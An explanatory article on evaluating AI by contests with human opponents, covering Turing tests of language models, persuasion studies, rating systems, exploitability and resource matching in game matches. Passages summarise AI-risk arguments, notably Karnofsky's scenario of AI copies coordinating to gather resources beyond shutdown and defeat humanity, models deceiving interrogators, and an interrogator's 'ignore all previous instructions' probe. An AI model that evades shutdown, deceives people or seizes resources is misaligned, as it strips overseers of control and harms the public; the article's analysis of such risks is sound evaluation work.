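# Testing AI Against Human Opponents as a Measure of Capability

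## What it means to test an AI against human opponents

Some tests measure an AI system by setting it against people who are trying to beat it. Researchers, companies and competition organisers have run such tests in board games, bargaining, persuasion, hacking and the defence of computer networks. Written tests are more common. Computer security shows the difference well, because the same language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can take both kinds of test.

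In a written test of computer security, the model takes a multiple-choice exam. A question might ask which flaw lets an attacker slip commands into a database. The answer key is fixed beforehand, and the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next. In a test against human opponents, the model defends a small company's network while people try to break in. When it closes one way in, the attackers look for another. They may notice that a certain alarm always draws the model's attention and set it off on purpose. The result depends partly on the model and partly on how good the attackers are, how long they have and how much they care about winning.

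The exam is a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored by the share answered correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, uses "benchmark" more broadly, for any combination of test data and scoring method that researchers share to compare models. Benchmarks are cheap, and a developer can rerun one every week during training. Their best-known weakness is that the questions don't change. Hernández-Orallo (2014) pointed out in *AI Evaluation* that when a problem set is small and public, a system can succeed by recognising each problem and looking up a stored solution. It is much harder to memorise responses to a person who is trying to win, but testing against people is slow and expensive, and opponents differ from one another.

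### Three types of contest

A direct contest is a test in which each side's actions change the other side's situation. Chess is the standard example, because a good move by one player leaves the other in a worse position. Attacking and defending a network is another.

In a parallel race, AI and humans work on the same tasks without affecting each other, and someone compares their scores afterwards. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* describes an annual Angry Birds competition in which both programs and people play the video game, and which people had dominated up to the time of writing. A program's shots have no effect on anyone else's game. Most headlines that an AI has "beaten" humans come from races of this sort. For example, an AI outscores doctors on a set of written cases, or law graduates on a bar exam, and the people may have done their part years earlier. If the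 humans would have got the same score without the AI taking part, they were not its opponents, and the result is a benchmark score with a human score for comparison.

A judged contest is a test in which AI and humans each try to win over a third person, whose response decides the result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a large contest of this kind, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. Unlike an exam, this test involves a person who can argue back. Each conversation had only one persuader, so the AI and the humans did not argue against each other, and the design partly resembles a parallel race.

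Hernández-Orallo had earlier sorted AI tests into human discrimination (people assess the system, or it competes against people under observation), problem benchmarks, and peer confrontation (matches). That scheme emphasizes how the score is produced. For judging danger, it matters more whether anyone was working against the system, and nobody is in a parallel race against the world's best humans.

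### Rivals and targets

The human in a judged contest can stand in one of two places. A rival wants the same prize as the AI, as the other side in a debate does. A target is the person the AI is working on: the listener, the voter, the employee with the password. (In chess the two roles fall together, since the opponent is both the competitor for the point and the person whose position suffers.)

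Comparing an AI with human rivals and measuring its effect on human targets give different results, and the persuasion study has numbers for both. The AI moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than random members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Its margin over rivals nearly halves when the rivals are better, but its effect on targets hardly changes. Adding each margin to the shift the humans achieved gives about 13 points in both cases, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

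Whether to measure an AI's success with its target or its margin over human rivals depends on the worry. An AI used for fraud only has to deceive the victim, even if the best human con artists would do better. In an election, the margin over the rival matters more because two campaigns compete for the same voters. An AI could also beat every human debater and still change few minds, if people rarely change their minds on that subject. Targets also differ in how hard they resist. A participant chatting about policy for a small fee resists less than someone who knows that one of two correspondents is a machine and has to work out which.

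### Turing's game and the chessboard

The oldest proposal in the field uses both kinds of human opponent. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator who sits in another room and communicates in writing. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. In this imitation game, now usually known as the Turing test, the interrogator is the machine's target and the human contestant is its rival.

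Turing recognised that the game might be unfair to the machine, since a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions, a forecast that later organisers often treated as a pass mark. It is doubtful that he wanted anyone to run the game. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he offered a thought experiment about what digital computers could be, and that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it as a definition of the problem and never contemplated a practical test. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, nevertheless put the game into practice from 1991 to 2019, but never awarded its silver or gold medal.

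*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) notes that Turing's first version of the imitation game, in 1948, used chess, and that one of the sample questions in his 1950 paper is a chess problem. Chess had the great advantage of needing no judge. No interrogator had to decide whether IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, or whether DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016. But such tests are narrow. Cohn describes games as usually a "closed world", in which a short tutorial can cover everything except how to play well. Hernández-Orallo also questioned who had won in 1997, suggesting that Deep Blue's research team had really defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

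The imitation game was open to any subject, but it was hard to score and easy to win by trickery. In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) objected that fooling a judge is peripheral to building human-level intelligence, that the scoring is subjective, and that the test shows gradual progress poorly. These criticisms seem right for an intelligence test, but the focus on fooling a judge is useful to someone who wants to know how well a machine deceives people.

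### Turing tests of language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with the three-party game. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and human witnesses over 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and an AI at once for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. A win rate of 50% for the AI means that interrogators did no better than chance. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

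Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of games when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The same model won only 36% with instructions that just explained the test and gave some useful context. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts and seven models. Prompting, equipping and tuning a model to get its best performance on a test is called elicitation, and here it doubled the score. Anyone who had tested only the plain version would have concluded that GPT-4.5 could not pass.

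Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the reverse result. They brought volunteers into rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, set no time limit, and ran Turing's original man-and-woman game for comparison. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games but were right in only 16 of 37 man-and-woman games. The machine therefore failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares the two games.

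The third experiment comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have seen less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They had the model draft its own instructions from the description of the experiment given to the human players, and added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. They scored the judges with an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts, with the least confident guesses counted as undecided. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, a ratio of 0.03.

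| Experiment | AI | Time limit | Games | Interrogator chose the AI as the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
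| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | none | 36 | 44% (8% undecided) |

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. Time may help interrogators a little, since LLaMa's win rate among online workers fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the fifteen-minute ones. But 56% is still a pass, the Finnish games ran for 30 to 100 minutes, and in the New Zealand data the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The model and its instructions look like a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is the oldest language model in the table, and it was prompted to answer in formal language. The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as the sign of a human, and when they judged by style they were wrong more often than right. A machine that writes formally loses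 that advantage. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody has run the New Zealand protocol with a newer model and a better prompt.

The Finnish result is also weaker than "pass" suggests. With 36 games, the data are compatible with a true identification ratio anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right roughly two times in three.

The opponents' skill is a separate problem. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and they probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The most accurate were the few who typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions. The experimenters offered no reward for a correct verdict and no practice with feedback, and they suggest trying both next. Their experiment is good evidence that a well-prompted model can pass for a person in a short chat with ordinary, unprepared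 people, but much weaker evidence that it could fool a trained investigator who had an hour.

### Why writers on AI risk care about opponents

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones called the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and said they seem to be really good at it. That makes the Turing test a test of dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if the system or a person misused it. Some of the most influential writing on AI risk defines the danger as an ability to prevail over people.

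In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's possible position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The book calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. No exam can measure such an advantage, because it depends on the opponents' strength as well. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. World domination may also be too high a bar for concern, since an AI could destroy much of humanity and itself without ever dominating the world.

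In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. Karnofsky estimates that if a company trained a system about as able as a human working remotely, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. If those copies coordinated against humanity, they could earn money, recruit human allies and build up resources somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky sets aside the question of why they would do so.

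This argument supports testing AI against people, but it also shows a limit of most such tests. A fair match puts one AI against one person, or evens out the time and resources on each side. Karnofsky's scenario depends on there being many copies of an AI, and a fair match removes that advantage. An AI that draws with a human expert may look harmless in the results, even though a million copies of it could be dangerous.

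A plainer objection is that much harm needs no opponent. Someone who asks a model for help making a chemical or biological weapon is not competing against anyone who can change tactics in response. The risk depends on whether the model can provide the right information and explain it to a person who lacks it. Researchers can study that with uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without AI help. Even the abilities that Karnofsky lists from Bostrom's account of a takeover do not all involve an opponent. Hacking, manipulating people and evading detection all meet resistance, but designing weapons and doing AI research mostly do not.

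The objection is sound, and it rules out treating contests as a general test of danger. But it does not apply to every stage of a weapon plot, since the plotter still has to get materials from suppliers and avoid the police, both of whom push back. In fraud, political manipulation, network intrusion and escape from human control, most of the difficulty is overcoming resistance, which exams don't test. Whether contests with people predict such harms better than knowledge benchmarks do has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one harm to the next.

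## What a win rate or a rating measures

A win rate is the share of games a player wins, usually with a draw counted as half a win. It is easy to understand but hard to apply to new opponents. If an AI wins 60% of its games against club players, no one can tell from that figure alone how it would do against professionals. Ratings are meant to solve this problem by turning the results of many matches into one number per player. The gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other, even if they have never played before.

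### From results to ratings

Most rating systems rest on the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Each player has a strength, which is a positive number, and A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts the same model on a more convenient scale. If a player's rating is R, the player's strength is 10^(R/400), and the formula becomes:

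expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect to score 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

After each game, the system compares the result with the prediction and moves the rating part of the way towards it:

new Ra = old Ra + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K sets how much ratings change after each match. If K is 20 and a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, the higher-rated player's expected score is 0.64, so a win adds 7.2 points, a draw subtracts 2.8 and a loss subtracts 12.8. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Researchers who already have a full set of results usually skip these updates and find the ratings that best fit all the matches.

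### How much a few matches can tell

Most studies that test AI against people include few matches because of the cost. Suppose an AI wins 15 of 25 matches against human experts. Its win rate is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is 0.098. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true win rate could be from about 41% to 79%. In Elo terms, the AI could be about 65 points weaker than the experts or 230 points stronger. At the same win rate, the study would need over 90 matches before the interval ruled out a 50% win rate, and about 370 to estimate the win rate to within five percentage points.

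Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the matches as independent. If five people played five matches each, the study sampled only five opponents. If they learned something about the AI as they played, the AI faced better-prepared opponents in the last five matches than in the first five.

Ratings remain uncertain even where matches are easy to run. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) ran 918 duels among 18 language models, 102 per model. The top model, GPT-5.4, was rated 1746, with a 95% interval from 1628 to 1959. When they randomly resampled the data to test the ranking's stability, the same three models took the top three places in only 61% of the samples.

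### Who was in the pool

Ratings have no fixed zero point, so adding 500 to every rating in a pool changes no predictions. This is why Henniger and Poesia could fix one model at 1000 and measure the others from there. An AI rated 2000 on a website for amateurs therefore can't be compared by rating with a human rated 2000 by a national federation, unless enough players compete in both pools to connect the two scales.

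The mix of opponents matters too, because a player's strengths may work better against some opponents than others. Suppose an AI beats Blake in 80% of games, Blake beats Casey in 80%, and Casey beats the AI in 80%. Such results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each player has an average win rate of 50%, so all three get the same Elo rating, and Elo wrongly predicts an even game for each pair when one player actually wins 80% of the time.

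Suppose a researcher compares the AI with "humans" by recruiting nine people who play like Blake and one who plays like Casey. The AI wins 74% of its games and seems to be about 180 points better than people. With nine Caseys and one Blake, the same AI wins 26% and seems to be about 180 points worse. The difference comes entirely from who was recruited, and playing more matches with either group would not reveal this.

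*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) found a cycle among three of the eight Go programs it examined. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other a policy network (which suggests moves). The third was Zen, an older program.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
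| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues got all three right by describing each program's style with two numbers in addition to its rating. Cycles are common enough that *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) gives them as a reason multiplayer AI competitions are so often run as tournaments.

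### Nash averaging and the spinning top

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, a way to stop the choice of opponents from deciding the result. It is based on a game in which two managers each choose a player, or a random mix of players, from the same list, and their choices then compete. Each manager wants the selection that does best against the other's. The two selections form a Nash equilibrium if neither manager can do better by changing only their own. Nash averaging finds the equilibrium mix and scores each player by its results against that mix, in log-odds. If there are several equilibrium mixes, it uses the one that weights the players most evenly.

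In the three-player example, the equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each player and everyone scores zero, so no player ranks above the others. If the researcher adds eight more people who play exactly like Blake, the nine of them share Blake's third and the AI's score stays at zero. If one player beats everyone, that player gets all the weight, and the method scores the others by how they do against that player.

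Nash averaging also works for scores on tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. Programs had seemed better than humans on this set, a well-known result, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first place. This suggests that the set contained too many games that suited the programs.

The equilibrium used in Nash averaging can change a lot when the results change slightly, and with 25 matches per pair, chance alone will change them slightly. Nash averaging also can't give weight to a person nobody recruited. If no one like Casey took part, the AI looks dominant under any method of averaging.

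Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that how much a tester should worry about cycles depends on the level of play. They picture all the possible strategies in a game as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is wide in the middle and thin both at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, and near perfect play.

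"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the top is extremely wide at middle levels of skill, where strategies can form long cycles, each beating the next. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, while the result is still open. They can then produce whatever result was fixed in advance for that pair of strategies. If each player can send n bits of information, about 2^n strategies can form a cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for at least 2^1000. Hardly anyone would play these strategies, since they aren't designed to win. The claim that the top narrows again near perfect play rests on evidence from nine games, all of which had the predicted shape.

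If that is right, a single rating is more trustworthy among champions than among ordinary volunteers, but it can still mislead about a particular strong player. A Go program far above professional level has lost repeatedly to a strategy designed to exploit it, so a program can win nearly all its normal games and still be far from perfect play. No one has shown that hacking or persuasion has this shape.

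### Exploitability

An average win rate measures how a player does against a given mix of opponents. Exploitability is how much a player loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. In a game that is the same for both sides, perfect play guarantees an expected score of at least 50%, so:

exploitability = 50% − (expected score against the worst possible opponent)

The AI in the earlier example scores 20% against Casey, so its exploitability is at least 30 percentage points. It may be higher, because another opponent could beat the AI more often than Casey does. Testers can only search for good counter-strategies, so the exploitability they measure is always a lower limit. Czarnecki and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 in which human players found exploits.

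Rock-paper-scissors shows that a machine with a better record can also be more exploitable. Against a crowd in which 80% of people play scissors and 20% play paper, a machine that always plays rock wins 80% of its games, but it loses every game to an opponent who notices the pattern and plays paper. A machine that chooses at random averages only 50% against the same crowd, with draws counted as half, but its exploitability is zero because no opponent can average more than 50% against it.

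Which measure matters for danger depends largely on who chooses the opponent. An attacking AI can usually choose its targets, and it often loses little when it fails. If it tries a fraud on 10,000 people and succeeds with 2% of them, it has 200 victims, even if a careful person would never fall for it. For this kind of attack, the useful figures are the average success rate across targets and the success rate against the weakest ones. Exploitability becomes important once defenders can learn from one attack and share a countermeasure before the next, because an attacker that always uses the same trick will then stop winning.

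The reverse is true for a defending AI, because the attackers choose the method. Suppose that an AI guarding a network stops 99 of 100 known techniques. It succeeds 99% of the time against attackers who pick a technique at random, but it may fail every time against attackers who have discovered the one it can't stop, and they can sell what they know. Exploitability is therefore the better measure here, though the average is still somewhat informative about opportunists who try whatever technique they have.

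Writers such as Karnofsky worry about AI systems that resist human control. People could beat an exploitable system if they found the right approach, but they might get only one attempt. Go players could lose many games while they looked for the weakness. If people had only one attempt to regain control, the AI's success against unprepared opponents would matter more than its exploitability.

### Intelligence as winning

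Some researchers have tried to define intelligence itself by success, in a way that would not depend on one game or one group of opponents. The best-known attempt is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent takes actions, and an environment sends back observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is:

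Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

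The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would rank above it. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence, but a system that was unbeatable only at hacking could also score low and would still be dangerous.

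Nobody can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition, as Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes limiting the environments to games. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weighting itself and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

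Under this weighting, beating people would add almost nothing to the score. A game against a skilled person is an environment that includes the person, and the shortest program that describes a skilled person is presumably very long. If the program for that game is even 1,000 bits longer than the program for a coin-guessing game, the game against the person gets 1/2^1000 as much weight.

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that an early trial of a prototype intelligence test gave humans about the same scores as relatively simple programs. They suspected that one reason was the lack of other agents in the test. But adding other agents makes the problem circular, because the test's difficulty then depends on the opponents' intelligence, which someone has to measure first. Choosing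 opponents at random would allow comparisons between two agents but wouldn't give a universal scale.

Their suggested solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, starts with a population of mostly very simple programs and lets them interact. Programs that earn little reward are more likely to be replaced, so each generation should be a harder test than the last. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call the process "apparently intractable" and offer it mainly as a guide to choosing opponents.

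*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) includes the opponents in the formula. It defines competitive social intelligence as the ability to perform best where other agents compete for the same rewards. An agent's score is its average reward over environments and over the possible line-ups of other agents in each one, with a chosen weight for every environment and every line-up. The main limitation, which the definition makes explicit, is that someone has to choose those weights. The researcher's choice between nine Blakes and nine Caseys is a specific case of this problem.

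*How to benchmark AGI* proposes a test called the Adversarial Game, and holds that a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if and only if it can consistently win this game against human players. It also argues that earlier definitions of AGI are special cases of the game.

The "if" half of the claim needs a game so broad that no specialist could win it, since Deep Blue's victory at chess didn't show general intelligence. Under the "only if" half, a system exactly as capable as a typical person would not count as AGI, and neither would the typical person, because equally able players each win about half their games and so neither wins consistently. The standard describes superiority over some group of humans, and the result depends on which group that is and how many wins count as "consistently".

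*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against the assumption behind all such scales, that minds can be ranked on a single line. It holds that even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and that such failures alone don't show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. A clever opponent who finds one of these failures may win every game. That result may be misleading as a measure of general intelligence, but a tester judging whether an AI can safely guard something needs to know about the failure.

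### When no human can win

A scale based on human opponents can't rate an AI precisely once people stop winning. If an AI wins all 25 of its matches, the best-fitting Elo lead is infinite. The results show only that its true win rate is probably above 89%, a lead of at least about 360 points. Human opponents also become almost useless for comparing one AI with another. Suppose one system beats the best humans in 99% of games and a second in 99.9%. By Elo's formula, the second is 400 points stronger and would beat the first about ten times in eleven. But in a thousand games against humans, the first would lose about ten and the second about one.

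One remedy is to give the human side an advantage, and another is to judge the moves instead of the result. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, developed a score for chess players that takes account of their mistakes, as judged by a strong chess program. This works well for grandmasters, but the best programs had negative totals for mistakes, which means they were better than the program judging them.

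AI systems can also play each other. Their ratings then keep rising, but the comparison with people gets weaker with each step. The claim that a new program is 1,000 points above the world champion may rest on a chain of matches between programs, and it assumes that strength is transitive throughout the chain.

Since 2025, several groups have also let language models write the tests. The idea dates back to at least 1535, when the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of his, while Fior solved none. When contestants write the questions, the test can get harder as they improve.

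In Henniger and Poesia's version, a model writes a puzzle in the form of a short computer program that checks an answer, and its opponent has to find an answer that passes. The model that wrote the puzzle must also supply a working answer, and forfeits the round if it can't. The ratings therefore partly measure how well a model judges which puzzles it can solve. GPT-5.5 at a low-effort setting solved 89% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-best rate of the 18 models, but came fourteenth in the ratings. Since it rarely failed to solve its opponents' puzzles, it must have lost most of its points by writing puzzles it couldn't solve itself.

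In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt everyone else's. They rated the results with the Rasch model from educational testing, which is mathematically the same as Bradley-Terry with a problem in place of one of the players. Any exam can therefore produce Elo-style ratings, so a rating alone is no evidence that an opponent was resisting. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. The problems got harder as stronger models joined. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 27.6% were missed by at least one of the previous top three solvers, compared with 8.0% of everyone else's. However, 39% of the problems were solved by every model, and GPT-5.4 ruled on disputed answers despite being a contestant.

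Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) found in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* that weaker models can write useful tests for stronger ones, at least on a small scale. Their models set each other multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code would output. Questions from four weaker models were enough to separate two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and the order held when the stronger models also set questions. When the researchers left out questions that the setters got wrong, models tended to write questions that favoured themselves. The test doesn't work for models that can run code, which solve every question trivially, and it may miss a blind spot that all the setters share.

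These designs need answers that a machine can check, which rules out most questions people argue about. Trusting the setter's own answer doesn't work, because the setter could pose a question about a number it picked in secret, or multiply two huge primes and require the factors. An approach called adversarial psychometrics tries to avoid the need for a checker. The setter commits to one of two answers, and several other models, the solvers, assign a probability to each. Solvers earn points for accurate probabilities, and the setter earns points when the solvers' probabilities are far apart. A question about a secret number then earns the setter little, since sensible solvers all give each answer 50%. But a setter can also create disagreement by committing to a false answer, so the method may reward deception as well as knowledge.

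These tests compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a model could beat a person. A rise in the ratings could leave the balance between AI and human defenders unchanged or shift it completely. The tests also resemble exams more than their duelling format suggests, because the opponent writes the question and then has no further influence on the solver. Henniger and Poesia found that their ratings correlated with five established benchmarks at between 0.69 and 0.84, and present this as a sign that the method works. The correlation is useful to anyone who wants a less expensive exam, but it also means that the ratings add little to the benchmarks for predicting danger.

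## Equal resources, limits and handicaps

An AI that finds more flaws in a program than a security expert may have run for ten minutes on one processor, or for a week on a thousand. The score could be the same in both cases, but it would mean something quite different. At least eight resources can differ between the two sides:

- time, counted as hours on the clock or as hours of actual work
- money, which means wages for people and running costs for a model
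- computing power
- the number of people, or of copies of the AI
- information, meaning what each side knows and can see during the contest
- speed of action, such as typing or aiming a mouse
- tools, such as search engines and hacking software
- preparation, including training, practice and study of the opponent

A test has matched resources if a rule or an adjustment makes some of the two sides' resources comparable. No test can match all of them, because people and programs turn one resource into another at different rates. If a program acts ten times as fast as a person, it can take ten times as many actions in an hour. If both are limited to the number of actions the person can take in an hour, the program uses only six minutes. If the program also costs less per hour than the person, equal hours mean unequal spending. Preparation is the hardest resource to compare. OpenAI trained its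 program for the video game Dota 2 on 128,000 CPU cores and 256 graphics processors, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), and no number of years of human practice is clearly equivalent to that training.

### Matching hours or matching cost

Suppose a program contains 20 security flaws. A human expert who charges $100 an hour finds 10 of them in ten hours. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself, costs $5 an hour. It can't recognise eight of the flaws, and in a ten-hour run it has a 50% chance of finding each of the other 12. The agent finds six flaws per run on average, so the expert wins 10–6 on average when both work for ten hours.

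The expert's $1,000 fee would pay for 20 runs of the agent. The chance that all 20 miss a particular findable flaw is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so together the runs almost certainly find all 12, and the AI wins 12–10 at equal cost. Doubling the budget could reverse the result again. If a second expert finds four flaws that the first missed, the human side has 14, while 40 runs of the agent still find only 12.

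"Equal hours" is ambiguous. The 20 runs could all happen at once and finish in the same ten hours as the expert, though they total 200 hours of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only the hours a person was actively working. Each participant had eight of these hours to speed up a model-training script with help from one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Including computing costs or the time the models ran unattended could give a different ratio.

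### Limits on speed and sight

The first big disputes about matching conditions for humans and AI came from fast video games. In StarCraft II, players build up an economy and command an army in real time, so a player who can give orders faster has an advantage. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in ten of eleven games in January 2019. AlphaStar seemed to be slower than its opponents. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* gives its reaction time as 350 milliseconds and its average speed as 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO.

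AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains why action counts don't settle whether the games were fair. Professionals often click repeatedly to no effect, which inflates their counts, while a program can avoid wasted clicks and never miss its target. Actions also matter more during a battle than between battles, so an average can hide a decisive burst of speed. AI Impacts considers the claim that AlphaStar won through superhuman speed and accuracy mostly correct, but harder to establish than it looks.

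The other complaint was about how much of the map AlphaStar could see. Human players see part of the map at a time, through a camera they have to move, but in its ten wins AlphaStar could view every visible part at once. In the eleventh game it had to use a camera, and MaNa won, though one game isn't enough to tell how much the camera affected the result.

DeepMind then tightened the rules. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* argues that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game. The new version always used a camera and had a stricter cap on its actions, which DeepMind (2019) worked out with TLO. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* placed it in the top 0.15% of the 90,000 players in its region, or roughly the top 135, though below the very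 best. The new version also had to play all three races, while the January matches used one race on one map, so the two results don't show how much the limits alone reduced its strength.

OpenAI made a similar adjustment in Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Its program, OpenAI Five, originally had a reaction time of about 80 milliseconds, a side effect of how it sampled the game. On average, an event was one and a half frames old when the program received it, and the program could respond one frame later, with each frame lasting 33 milliseconds. OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds before a public match in August 2018. It saw no evidence that play had changed, which it attributed to the program's strength in teamwork. Comparing win rates with and without the added delay would have given better evidence than this impression.

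OpenAI Five still read the game's data directly, because drawing the screen for it during training would have taken thousands more graphics processors. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a review of fairness in matches between AI and humans, even a program that plays from the screen can judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell.

| Contest | Conditions for the AI | Human side | Result |
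|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Sees all visible areas at once | TLO and MaNa | AI won 10–0 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Has to move a camera | MaNa | Human won 1–0 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Camera, stricter cap on actions | Players on the European servers | AI in top 0.15% |
| OpenAI Five, early August 2018 | 200 ms delay, restricted rules, picks its own heroes | Team in the top 0.05% of players | AI won 2–0 |
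| OpenAI Five, same event | Audience picks the AI's heroes | Same team | Humans won 1–0 |
| OpenAI Five, late August 2018 | Third party picks the heroes, fewer restrictions | Top professionals | Humans won 2–0 |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Restricted rules | OG, the 2018 world champions | AI won 2–0 |

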